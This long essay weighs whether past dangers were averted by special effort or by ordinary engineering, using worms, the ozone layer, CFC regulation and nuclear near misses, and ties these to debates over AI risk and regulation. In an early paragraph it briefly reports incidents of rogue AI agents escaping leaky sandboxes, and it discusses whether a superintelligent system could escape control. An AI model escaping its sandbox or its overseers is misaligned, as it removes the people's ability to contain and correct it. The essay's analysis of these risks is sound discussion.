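In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun* (2023), LeCun rejected the idea that a superintelligent system would escape our control as soon as somebody turned it on. He compared this scenario to engineers in 1960 building the first transatlantic jet, putting a thousand people in it without a test flight, and hoping it wouldn't blow up. He said airliners actually became very safe through decades of fine tuning and careful engineering. The magazine's editors added a note that this trial and error had killed thousands of passengers.

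LeCun also uses jets to argue that it is too early to worry. He told the BBC in 2023 that asking how to control human-level AI was like asking somebody in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, according to TechSpot. The same year, he compared regulating AI to regulating jet airlines before anyone had invented them, as Gizmodo reported. This is a separate claim, and the history of jets doesn't establish it. Even if airliners became safe through repeated repair, other ways of making them safe might have worked too, and earlier safety work might have been useful. Drug companies now have to test a medicine before they sell it because untested medicines harmed people in earlier generations.

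LeCun was still comparing AI to jets in October 2026, when he said in Seoul that building AI to proper safety standards is safer than building a jet. He added that an all-powerful AI can't suddenly appear, because progress comes gradually and in many separate fields, as 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. Constantin (2026), in *'I think he's completely deluded'*, reports that he blames the recent incidents with rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes, the closed computer environments that are supposed to isolate them. If he is right, the incidents were ordinary engineering failures that engineers can fix.

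*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports LeCun's confidence about AI. Careful engineering is part of his reason, but he also told TIME that intelligent machines would have no desire to dominate anyone, which is a claim that the hazard is low to begin with. Pinker relies on both arguments too. Someone who accepts only their account of how engineering contained past dangers has less reason for confidence than they do.

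The response to computer worms is an example of *resilience*, a system's ability to absorb a shock and keep working. A worm is a program that copies itself between machines through a flaw in software they share. In a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, published in 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan write that worms did billions of dollars of damage, and that for a time fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Software companies responded by paying outsiders to report flaws, testing their programs automatically, and getting better at distributing fixes. The solution was not to restrict access to computers or the internet.

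A repair can stop a worm without reaching every machine. Suppose each infected machine would infect five others if nobody had fixed the flaw. Once more than 80% of machines have the fix, each infected machine infects fewer than one other on average, and the worm dies out. Owners who never installed the fix are then fairly safe too.

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was painful. Attackers had a large advantage for a while, and the two researchers think government help with security might have reduced the harm. But the internet survived its worms, and people could learn from each attack because it left most of the world intact.

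### Why the two versions lead to different AI policies

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote the second essay in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson agrees with them that AI will change the job market slowly, but he thinks its risks are abnormal because new abilities emerge that even the developers did not expect. He concludes that governments may need to take extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from releasing products that are too dangerous.

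Thompson didn't define "extraordinary", so Kapoor and Narayanan did. They say a measure is more extraordinary if it restricts people because of harm they might do rather than harm that has occurred. It is also more extraordinary if it burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or if it relies on emergency powers and executive orders instead of the normal process of government. The more of these features a measure has, the better the justification it needs.

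Kapoor and Narayanan accept that nuclear weapons required some such measures. Limiting the spread of those weapons took inspectors, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. The limits were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium or something equally hard to get. They see no similar bottleneck for AI. They think rivals can match the most advanced systems within months, so governments would have to keep tightening the restrictions. They also point to the American government's attempts to restrict encryption software, which it feared would help criminals. It opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. The government eventually lifted the restrictions, and online banking and shopping now depend on encryption.

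Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spend the effort on defences. They want AI to help find security flaws in hospitals, schools and power grids before attackers do. They also want better checks on synthetic DNA orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials, to make biological attacks harder. These measures would be useful whether or not the attacker used AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to agree to stop the development of superhuman AI. This makes sense if ordinary work removes little of the hazard, since the risk without a special effort would then be close to h. If ordinary work removes nearly all of it, a ban would prevent little harm and give up many of the benefits. People can therefore agree on how dangerous past technologies were and still recommend opposite policies. The history of cars can't settle whether the ordinary mechanisms would work for AI.

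The two sides can even claim the same success. The February essay treats the well-behaved chatbot as an achievement of people who worried about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor say the training behind this behaviour was instrumental in getting chatbots to market, which makes it look more like product development. Both descriptions may be accurate. To choose between them, we would need to know whether companies would have done the work if nobody had been worried about safety.

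The same difficulty affects the historical examples. Many regulations that now seem ordinary followed an alarm. In 1906 Congress passed a meat inspection law after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* disgusted its readers. New York tightened its factory laws after a fire killed 146 clothing workers in 1911. Congress imposed federal safety standards on cars in 1966, the year after Ralph Nader accused manufacturers of neglecting known dangers. Congress might have acted eventually without Nader, but the history of the car doesn't show that safety would have come without people like him.

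Part of the confusion is that "special" and "extraordinary" mean different things. An effort is special if it might well not have happened, while Kapoor and Narayanan call a measure extraordinary because of the kind of power it uses. The ozone treaty is a standard example of a special effort. By Kapoor and Narayanan's criteria it looks fairly mild, because it restricted the makers and users of the harmful chemicals and went through normal diplomacy and legislation. So an effort can take an ordinary legal form and still depend on scientists whom politicians might have ignored.

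Supporters of ordinary engineering admit some of this. In an article adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker counts the ozone hole and atmospheric nuclear testing among the global problems the world has dealt with. He expects that solving climate change and removing the threat of nuclear war will take enormous persuasion, pressure and will. Kapoor and Narayanan say that the defences they recommend won't appear automatically, and that the American government has a poor record of paying for them. If that continues, they expect governments to impose harsher and less effective restrictions. Their account suggests that even normal policymaking may need somebody to push for it.

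### Elephant repellent

Both versions face the objection that anyone can credit prevention when no disaster occurs. Pinker compares the programmers who took credit for the uneventful start of the year 2000 to the salesman in an old joke, who says his elephant repellent must work because there are no elephants for thousands of miles.

The special-effort version is easy to criticize because its supporters can always say that the warning worked. But Pinker's joke also applies to his own side, the people who trust ordinary engineering. If AI never causes a catastrophe, they can credit testing, liability and safety culture without identifying a single catastrophe that these prevented.

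Readers of the February essay raised this problem in the comments. One reader asked how anyone could know that the examples were real. Another accepted that the falling death rate on the roads shows that *something* about car safety is working, though it doesn't prove the value of any one measure, such as rumble strips. That reader found the year 2000 problem harder to judge. A few disastrous computer failures would have let people estimate what the repairs had achieved everywhere else, but without any, the reader saw no way to rule out that the danger was overblown and the money wasted.

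The author replied that the essay was aimed at people who say such problems were completely made up. The author agreed that it was fair to ask whether the response was proportionate to the risk, but did not feel qualified to answer. Still, the author thought analysts could in principle estimate what would have happened, using the methods industries already apply to risk and past near misses. As evidence, the author cited the 2024 failure at the security company CrowdStrike, which disrupted services ranging from international flights to medical facilities.

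This reply is rightly a partial concession. The CrowdStrike failure shows that one software fault can cause trouble in many places at once, but it was a different fault, so it is little evidence of how many systems would have failed in 2000. Another commenter had a better idea, though only in an imagined conversation, where a manager asks an engineer whether the company's programs will really crash, and the engineer says that they have already moved the clock forward and watched the programs fail. A test like this produces evidence of the danger before anyone repairs it, so the evidence remains after the repair succeeds.

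A good claim of prevention should therefore include how the harm would have occurred, what work stopped it, and what harm to expect without that work. The estimate of that harm has to rest on evidence other than the absence of a disaster. The salesman did spread the powder, but he has no evidence that elephants would otherwise have come.

We can test a claim with these details. Suppose a company says that its repair stopped a dangerous worm, and that any connected machine without the repair has a 50% chance of infection within a week. Researchers connect ten unrepaired machines for a week. If the company is right and the infections are independent, all ten will stay clean only about once in a thousand trials, so we should doubt the claim if they do. If half of them are infected while the repaired machines stay clean, we have good evidence that the repair mattered.

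By this standard, Yudkowsky and Soares make a better claim about ozone than about nuclear war. They name the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer and the treaty that banned them, so their claim mainly lacks an estimate of the harm that would have followed without the treaty. On nuclear war, they say only that humanity rose to the occasion, without specifying who did what or which war that prevented.

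## The ozone layer: what would have happened without the treaty

Atmospheric scientists have used the chemistry of ozone depletion to make several estimates of the harm that Yudkowsky and Soares left out.

### How chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of the usual two. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 35 kilometres up, where it absorbs much of the ultraviolet radiation that causes sunburn and skin cancer. Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units. According to NOAA (2026), the American ocean and atmosphere agency, 100 units would make a layer one millimetre thick at the pressure of the air near the ground. A healthy ozone layer would be about three millimetres thick at that pressure.

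Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Chemists developed them around 1930 to replace refrigerants that were poisonous or caught fire, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans and foam. They seemed ideal because they react with almost nothing. But the same stability allows them to reach the ozone layer intact:

1. CFCs leak from a can or a refrigerator. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so over several years air currents carry them up to the stratosphere.
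2. Strong ultraviolet light there splits the molecules and frees chlorine atoms.
3. A chlorine atom reacts with ozone and leaves ordinary oxygen behind: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The chlorine monoxide (ClO) meets a single oxygen atom, and the chlorine comes loose again: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

One chlorine atom can repeat the last two steps thousands of times before it ends up in a more stable compound, such as hydrogen chloride.

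In winter, a ring of strong winds over Antarctica called the polar vortex traps very cold air, where thin clouds form. Reactions on the cloud particles turn the stable compounds back into forms of chlorine that sunlight easily splits. When the sun returns in spring, the chlorine destroys much of the ozone above the continent within weeks, causing the seasonal loss known as the "ozone hole".

### From the first warning to the treaty

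Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists in California, first warned that CFCs could destroy ozone in the journal *Nature* in 1974. They based the warning on laboratory chemistry, before anyone had observed any ozone loss. Even so, Americans bought fewer spray cans, and in 1978 their government banned most sprays that used CFCs. Other uses of CFCs continued to grow, and by the mid-1980s world production was rising again.

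In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third, from around 300 Dobson units to below 200. No model had predicted this, because modellers had left out reactions on cloud particles. Experts had underestimated the danger over Antarctica, unlike in the cases Mueller and Landau-Taylor collect, where experts overestimated a danger.

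Scientists still disagreed about the cause of the ozone hole, and some suspected changes in the winds or the solar cycle. In August and September 1987, researchers flew instruments into the hole from southern Chile. They found that ozone was low where chlorine monoxide was high, which was strong evidence against those theories. But governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before the researchers had published their results.

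The Protocol as adopted would not have saved the ozone layer. It required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s and gave developing countries ten more years. Since CFCs last for decades, chlorine would have kept building up. In London in 1990, governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and set up a fund to pay developing countries' costs. In Copenhagen in 1992, they brought the date for industrial countries forward to 1996, while developing countries had until 2010.

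Every country has ratified the treaty. The Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves it, says 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out. To continue this work, governments agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for the treaty's fund for 2027–2029. The money will help countries phase out the first replacements for CFCs, which also damage ozone, and cut back a later group of substitutes, which do not damage ozone but warm the climate. Governments added this later group to the treaty in Kigali in 2016.

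### The world avoided

*What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) estimated what the treaty had prevented. The study used a computer model in which chemistry, radiation and winds affect one another, and assumed that nobody regulated ozone-depleting substances and their production grew by 3% a year.

In this simulation, the world loses 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. The polar losses last all year instead of only a season. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics stays about constant until 2053, then almost vanishes within five years. By then the air there is cold enough for the kind of reactions that cause the Antarctic hole. By 2060, the radiation that burns skin has more than doubled in the northern middle latitudes in summer.

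The basic chemistry behind these figures is well tested. The sudden collapse over the tropics is less certain because it also depends on how the model's winds respond to the loss of ozone. *It's official*, a blog review of the work, notes that the simulation didn't let CFCs warm the surface of the sea, although they are powerful greenhouse gases. The simulation also left out how the extra ultraviolet light would change the chemistry of the lower atmosphere.

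The growth rate is an economic assumption that chemists cannot test. At 3% a year, factories in 2065 would make ten times as much as in 1987. Over the 78 years between, they would make about 300 times the 1987 output, roughly four times as much as if production had stayed flat. This partly explains why the 1974 forecast that Solomon recalls, which assumed constant use, was so much milder.

A growth rate of 3% a year was a reasonable assumption. Production had grown much faster than that before 1974, although it then fell for several years as people gave up spray cans. Even constant production would have raised CFC concentrations for decades, because the main CFCs survive in the atmosphere for roughly 50 to 100 years. More CFCs would therefore almost certainly have destroyed much more ozone, but the loss might not have reached 67% until long after 2065, if ever. The 17% figure for 2020 depends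 less on the assumed growth rate, because production would have grown to only about 2.7 times its 1987 level by then.

Two later studies estimated what the extra radiation would have done. *Skin Cancer Risks Avoided by the Montreal Protocol* (Arjan van Dijk and colleagues, 2013) combined models of ozone and sunlight with a model of how skin cancer depends on exposure. It estimated that by 2030 the treaty would be preventing about two million cases of skin cancer a year worldwide, or 14% of the total. Most skin cancers are not fatal. The estimate depends relatively little on the growth rate, because it stops in 2030 and many of those cancers would come from exposure decades earlier. It depends more on behavior, because people might have stayed out of a harsher sun.

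Strong ultraviolet light stunts many plants, and stunted plants take less carbon dioxide out of the air. In *The Montreal Protocol Protects the Terrestrial Carbon Sink*, Paul Young and colleagues (2021) estimated that if CFC production had grown by 3% a year, plants and soils would have held 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon by the end of the century. The carbon left in the air would have warmed the world by another 0.5 to 1.0°C. The CFCs themselves would have added about 1.7°C as greenhouse gases, for a total of roughly 2.5°C.

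Most of that warming follows from well-understood physics if we accept the growth rate. The rest comes from plants, and estimating it requires a further assumption about how badly they would grow under much stronger ultraviolet light than most field experiments have used, so Young and colleagues gave a wide range.

### Would companies and governments have cut CFCs anyway?

All three studies compare the world under the treaty with one in which nobody reacts, even when the ozone over the tropics disappears. This is a reasonable way to estimate intrinsic hazard. But people would surely have done something without the treaty, so we have to measure its own effect against that response.

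The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued that countries would have cut CFC emissions considerably without the treaty. Their paper *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (1997) examined the emissions of 61 countries between 1986 and 1989, mostly before the treaty's first limits took effect. Countries had already made substantial cuts, and richer countries tended to cut more, as we would expect if each was acting in its own interest. Murdoch and Sandler suggested that the treaty may have been largely symbolic, formalizing reductions that governments were already prepared to make.

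American estimates from the time make it plausible that the United States would have cut its use of ozone-depleting chemicals without a treaty. In 1987 the Environmental Protection Agency put the benefit of the Montreal Protocol to the United States at about $3.6 trillion, mostly from avoided cancer deaths, and the cost at $21 billion. The agency expected a benefit of about $1.4 trillion for the same cost even if the United States acted alone.

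But the early cuts are weak evidence that the later ones would have happened without the treaty. Most of the large producing countries signed it in 1987, so companies that cut in 1988 may have been preparing for limits they knew were coming. The first cuts were also the cheapest, because companies can replace the gas in spray cans more easily than the coolant in millions of refrigerators. And developing countries still used little CFC in the late 1980s. If China and India had supplied their whole populations with refrigerators that used CFCs, they could have offset much of the rich countries' cuts.

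The economist Scott Barrett therefore gives the treaty more credit. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), he argues that its trade measures gave countries more reason to join. Members could not trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty, and were to stop importing products that contained them. An outsider that exported refrigerators or cars with air conditioning would lose customers every time another country joined, and once enough had joined, it would be better off joining too. The measures also stopped CFC factories from moving to countries outside the treaty. Members had a reason to enforce the measures, since otherwise their own companies would lose business to outsiders.

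Nearly all countries joined, as Barrett's argument predicts. But China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the London meeting had promised them money, so it is hard to say how much the money and the trade restrictions each mattered. Members also rarely had to use the restrictions, and a threat that works without being used leaves little evidence of its effect, as in the preparedness paradox.

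The behaviour of DuPont, the American company that was the largest CFC producer, is some evidence that the industry would not have changed by itself. DuPont cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when the threat of further regulation receded. The substitutes were going to cost more, and few customers would pay extra while CFCs were legal. The company resumed the research in 1986 and announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. By then governments had signed the treaty, and days earlier a panel of scientists had reported that ozone was declining well beyond Antarctica. Some electronics companies later found that they could clean circuit boards more cheaply without CFCs, but most of them started looking for another method only when they expected to lose access to CFCs.

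Even if Murdoch and Sandler are right that governments would have made the early cuts without a treaty, this doesn't support the low-hazard reading, because those governments were responding to a real danger. It also gives little support to the ordinary-engineering version. Without the warnings from Molina and Rowland and from Halley Bay, customers had no reason to complain about a product that worked well and harmed nobody nearby. Murdoch and Sandler's result mostly shifts credit from the diplomats to the scientists, and the work of both counts as special effort under the special-effort version.

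The Protocol's success was not obvious in advance. Richard Stolarski, one of Newman's co-authors, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected it to work as well as it did, though he added that he had been naive about the politics.

### When the rules lapsed

The Montreal Protocol is still in force, but some manufacturers briefly ignored it, which comes close to testing what happens when people withdraw a precaution.

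CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers used to make insulating foam. Governments had reported almost no new production since 2010, so emissions should have kept falling as the gas left in old foam and equipment leaked away. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, after 2012. The following year Matt Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40–60% of the increase to eastern China. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already interviewed Chinese foam makers who said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better.

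The Chinese authorities inspected foam factories and closed illegal production sites. Montzka and colleagues reported in 2021 that global emissions had fallen back to about their level before the rise by 2019. The episode is good evidence that CFCs had not simply become obsolete, and that at least some companies would return to them if nobody was checking. It also shows that enforcement can work quickly. But the extra emissions were only around 4% of annual global emissions at their peak in the late 1980s, so we can't infer from this episode whether companies would return to CFCs on a large scale if the treaty ended.

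A gap in the treaty provides a second test of whether its rules made a difference. The treaty exempts *feedstocks*, chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because its drafters assumed that only about 0.5% would escape and that production would decline. Reimann (2026) finds that leakage is typically 3.6% and that production has been rising. If factories continue to leak at this rate, the ozone layer over the middle latitudes could take about seven years longer to recover. Emissions from the controlled uses fell almost to nothing while the exempt use grew. This is what we would expect if the rules made a difference, though the comparison is imperfect, since governments exempted feedstocks partly because they thought them harmless.

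Scientists caught the CFC-11 violations because monitoring stations happened to be downwind. Large parts of the world, especially in the global South, have few or no stations, so a similar violation in South America or Africa might take longer to find. According to the Ozone Secretariat, governments discussed new stations at their meeting in November 2026 but could not agree on how to run them or on measures against illegal trade.

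### Recovery, and how bad it would have been

If CFCs caused the damage, ozone should recover as their chlorine leaves the stratosphere. The evidence so far supports this, although the weather makes recovery hard to see in any single year. In 2025 the Antarctic hole was one of the smallest in decades. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) reports that the ozone shortfall peaked at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. A year later the hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 9.6 million square miles.

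Chlorine levels could not have changed enough in a year to explain the difference between the 2025 and 2026 holes. NOAA attributes the 2026 hole to an unusually powerful polar vortex. Paul Newman, who led the 2009 study, estimates that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chlorine and bromine levels of 2000. The difference between the two years was mostly weather, so neither hole is good evidence of whether the treaty worked.

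The long-run trend is more informative. Ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen about a third of the way from their peak in 2000 to their level before the ozone hole appeared. The United Nations assessment of 2022, the latest published in full, projects that if current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* repeats these dates. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) gives a later estimate for the Antarctic hole, the 2070s. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

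The physical hazard is therefore about as well established as any hazard that people have prevented. The treaty's contribution to preventing it is much less certain, because governments would have made some cuts without it and might have made more as the damage grew. Even so, governments that waited until the harm was obvious would have had to live with it for generations, because half of the longest-lived common CFC remains in the air after about 70 years.

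Ozone loss would probably not have caused human extinction. People in the high Andes already live under ultraviolet radiation more than twice as strong as that of a northern European summer. They get more sun damage, but they farm and raise children. People elsewhere could have covered up and stayed indoors at midday, but crops, wild plants and ocean plankton could not. The effect on food is the most worrying part of the scenario and one of the least certain, particularly if ozone had kept falling after 2065. But none of the three studies projects the end of humanity. The intrinsic hazard of CFCs was high for severe damage to health, farming and climate across the world, but there is no comparable evidence that it was high for human extinction.

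## Nuclear weapons and reactors: safeguards, weak motives or luck

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Nobody can model a world without nuclear safeguards the way chemists modelled one without the ozone treaty, so the evidence comes from near misses and from comparing times and places with different safeguards.

A nuclear catastrophe could start in several ways. A leader could order an attack, perhaps in the mistaken belief that the enemy had already fired. A soldier could use a weapon without permission. Or a bomb could explode by accident, which would be terrible in itself and could start a war if a government mistook the explosion for an attack.

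### What each safeguard prevents

A typical nuclear bomb has a core of plutonium or uranium inside a shell of ordinary explosive. The shell must detonate in a precise pattern to squeeze the core evenly and cause a nuclear explosion. A fire or a crash is more likely to detonate it at a single point. Engineers call a bomb *one-point safe* if a detonation at a single point would almost never cause a nuclear explosion. The American standard, which dates from 1968, allows at most a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear yield above about two kilograms of TNT.

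One-point safety doesn't help if the bomb's own firing circuit sends the signal to detonate. American engineers introduced *strong-link/weak-link design* in the 1970s to address this danger. The strong link is a tough switch that keeps electricity away from the detonators until it receives a pattern of signals that a short circuit is very unlikely to produce. The weak link is a part that the bomb needs to detonate, and engineers choose one that fails early in a fire. Heat should therefore disable the bomb before damaging the strong link.

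Coded locks, called *permissive action links*, stop a soldier or thief who has a bomb from using it without the code, but they don't restrain a president who has the code.

The other safeguards are political. The hotline between Washington and Moscow, set up in 1963, lets the two governments explain an accident or clear up a misunderstanding. Arms treaties limit how many weapons each side has and often let each inspect the other's, so that neither has to assume the worst. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is meant to keep the number of nuclear states small. It recognises five, and all other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that these members are not diverting uranium or plutonium from power stations and laboratories to bombs. Before 1991 they missed a secret programme in Iraq, partly because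 they visited only the sites Iraq had declared. Governments agreed on wider inspection powers in 1997, but not every country has accepted them.

Safety also competes with readiness. A government wants its bombs always to explode when it gives the order and never otherwise. Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, credits the journalist Eric Schlosser with this formulation and adds that the two aims can conflict.

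In the early 1950s American crews kept each bomb's core separate until they needed it. In March 1958 a bomber accidentally dropped a bomb on South Carolina, and the ordinary explosive went off and injured several people. A nuclear explosion was impossible because the core wasn't inside. But the Air Force was already switching to "sealed-pit" bombs, which have the core built in and are always ready. That year an officer assured President Eisenhower that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion with these weapons "approaches zero", according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). A 1959 study at Sandia, the American laboratory responsible for bombs' arming and firing systems, concluded, however, that a useful weapon could never be absolutely safe.

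The change to sealed-pit bombs shows the risk of giving up a precaution. Bombers carrying the new weapons crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968. Neither crash caused a nuclear explosion, but both scattered plutonium and required major clean-ups.

### Three explanations for survival

The low-hazard explanation comes from Mueller, whose doubts about AI alarm rest partly on this history. In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), he argues that Cold War leaders had little reason to want a major war. They remembered the Second World War and were mostly content with their position after it, and Soviet doctrine relied on revolutions abroad rather than on invading the West. Mueller compares nuclear war to jumping from a fiftieth-floor window and ordinary war to jumping from the fifth floor. He argues that a person who is reasonably happy with life won't jump from either,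 even though the higher fall is worse.

Many strategists agree that leaders were unwilling to fight, but attribute this to nuclear deterrence, the threat that an attack would bring retaliation. Mueller thinks leaders would have kept the peace even without the bomb.

Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013) provides much of the evidence for safeguards. It describes how engineers at Sandia argued for years, often against military resistance, for better switches and locks. Schlosser notes that the United States has built about 70,000 nuclear weapons and that none has exploded by accident or without authorization, and he credits the people who looked after them. But he thinks luck also played a part, and his subtitle refers to "the illusion of safety".

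The French political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argues that people mistake luck for control. In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), he warns that overconfidence about controlling nuclear weapons is itself dangerous. Luck, as he roughly defines it, is when the world avoids a nuclear explosion because of something outside the system of control, or because part of that system failed, for example when an officer disobeyed an order. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020), he says that leaders have long admitted that luck mattered, but scholars have mostly left it out of their explanations.

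Each explanation fits some routes to catastrophe better than others. Leaders who don't want a war are unlikely to start one deliberately, and they may doubt a report that the enemy has started one. But their motives don't affect whether a bomb explodes when the aircraft carrying it breaks up.

### Goldsboro, 1961

Around midnight on 23 January 1961, an American B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. Each had a yield of about four megatons, more than 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

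As the aircraft twisted, it pulled a safety pin out of one of the bombs. Most of the other arming devices then worked as they would have after a deliberate drop. The bomb generated its own power, pressure switches closed, the parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries came on. When the bomb hit the ground, a switch inside it sent the firing signal. An arming switch that the crew had to operate from the cockpit was still set to "safe", so the bomb did not explode.

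Engineers had designed that switch to prevent a nuclear explosion, and it did. Wellerstein describes an internal Sandia film in which safety engineers acknowledge that some people could say the bomb worked exactly as designed, while others could say that all but one switch operated. The engineers add that the same type of switch had operated by accident in more than thirty other incidents.

The second bomb's parachute did not open, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery. The impact turned its arming switch to "armed" but also damaged the contacts inside. The National Security Archive says this bomb was not close to exploding. Still, the crash had moved the same kind of switch that saved the first bomb, and no engineer had planned for the damaged contacts.

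According to Arms Control Wonk (2013), Sandia scientist Parker Jones reviewed the Goldsboro accident eight years later and noted that three of the first bomb's four safety devices had failed. Suppose its designers had assumed that each device had a 1% chance of failing in a crash, independently of the others. All four would then fail in one crash in 100 million, and exactly three would fail in about one in 250,000. The United States had only a few dozen serious nuclear weapons accidents in the whole Cold War. When three devices fail in one of them, it is much more likely that one event can defeat several devices together than that the devices failed independently. At Goldsboro, the loss of a single pin let the fall trigger most of the remaining steps.

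Jones concluded that the bomb was not safe enough to carry on constant airborne patrol, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina*. The Pentagon ended those patrols only in 1968, after the crash in Greenland.

### Cuba, 1962

In October 1962 American spy planes found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy blockaded the island, and after thirteen days of crisis the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. The first histories, mostly by Kennedy's associates, credited the outcome to his brilliant management. Historians now tend to describe a dangerous draw that the two sides reached through miscalculation, late compromise and good luck, according to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (Morgan, 2023).

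The leaders' behavior gives Mueller some support. In *Martin J. Sherwin gives a reinterpretation of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Sherwin (2020) says the crisis ended peacefully partly because neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev wanted a war, Kennedy rejected military advice to attack, and they were lucky. The historian Sergey Radchenko writes in Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* that Khrushchev was horrified when Fidel Castro hinted at a nuclear strike. Khrushchev believed that any nuclear war would be suicidal. This belief shows that he was unwilling to fight, but it fits deterrence better than Mueller's claim that the weapons made no difference.

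Leaders who did not want war could still have ended up in one. Glaeser (2025), in *Driving Toward Nuclear War*, argues that Kennedy and Khrushchev both lost some control of their forces once these had left their peacetime routines. Each leader assumed the other was still in full control and read local incidents as deliberate moves. Glaeser also thinks American voters' hostility to communism limited Kennedy's choices so much that he would probably have called for an invasion if Khrushchev had not given way. There were about 40,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, and some of their short-range nuclear weapons were ready for use. American intelligence believed there were only a few thousand troops.

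An incident on 27 October shows how little the leaders controlled. An American U-2 spy plane returning from the North Pole strayed into Soviet airspace, and Soviet fighters chased it for 300 miles. The Americans sent two fighters to escort it home, armed with nuclear missiles because of the alert. Either pilot could have fired one by himself. The mechanical and procedural controls that should have prevented this were gone, and the political scientist Scott Sagan observes in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that the only remaining control was the pilots' discipline. That discipline held, as their training intended, and the U-2, out of fuel, glided out of Soviet airspace after the Soviet fighters had turned back to refuel.

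The other incident involved B-59, a Soviet submarine with nuclear torpedoes. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a review for the British institute Chatham House, describes how American ships dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. Washington had told Moscow about these signals, but nobody had told the submarine's captain, Valentin Savitsky. He couldn't contact his superiors, thought war might have begun, and talked of firing. Another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded him to wait. On B-59 three senior officers had to agree to a launch, while the other submarines on the mission needed only two. Requiring agreement was a deliberate safeguard, but it depended on at least one officer keeping calm.

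Radchenko is sceptical of this story, which he says relies on contradictory recollections. He cites another historian's judgement that the chance of Savitsky starting a nuclear war was "exceedingly small". Even if Savitsky had sunk an American ship, Kennedy would still have had to decide how to respond. The submarine incident is therefore weaker evidence for luck than its fame suggests. By contrast, Lebow and Pelopidas examined how else the crisis could have gone and, according to Lebow (2023) in *Facing Nuclear War*, concluded that the risk of unintended escalation was higher than people generally assume.

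Most of the famous nuclear safeguards didn't exist in 1961 and 1962, so they can't explain why the world survived those years. The hotline, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and strong-link/weak-link design all came later, and Kennedy had ordered coded locks for American weapons in Europe only a few months before the Cuban missile crisis.

### False alarms, 1979–1983

On 9 November 1979 someone accidentally fed data from an exercise into the American missile warning system, which showed a Soviet attack. Officers checked separate radars, which showed no missiles. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused another false alarm. A general telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, to say that 220 missiles were on their way, and called again to correct the number to 2,200. About a minute before Brzezinski was due to tell President Carter, the general called a third time to say that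 no other warning system had detected any missiles.

In both cases the barrier was a comparison with independent sensors, and it worked as designed. But the precautions taken after the first alarm did not prevent the second, and the second check came uncomfortably late.

The Soviet false alarm of September 1983 is harder to classify. A new satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to pass the warning to his superiors at once, since they would have had only eight to ten minutes to respond. He called it a false alarm because he thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles and he saw no other evidence of a launch. Sunlight had probably triggered the satellite warning.

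No rule told Petrov to do this, so the barrier was his own judgement. It may not have been the last barrier. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that someone higher up might also have doubted the alarm, and a former Soviet general said such alarms were frequent. But if Petrov had passed it on, his superiors would have had less time to decide and more reason to believe it.

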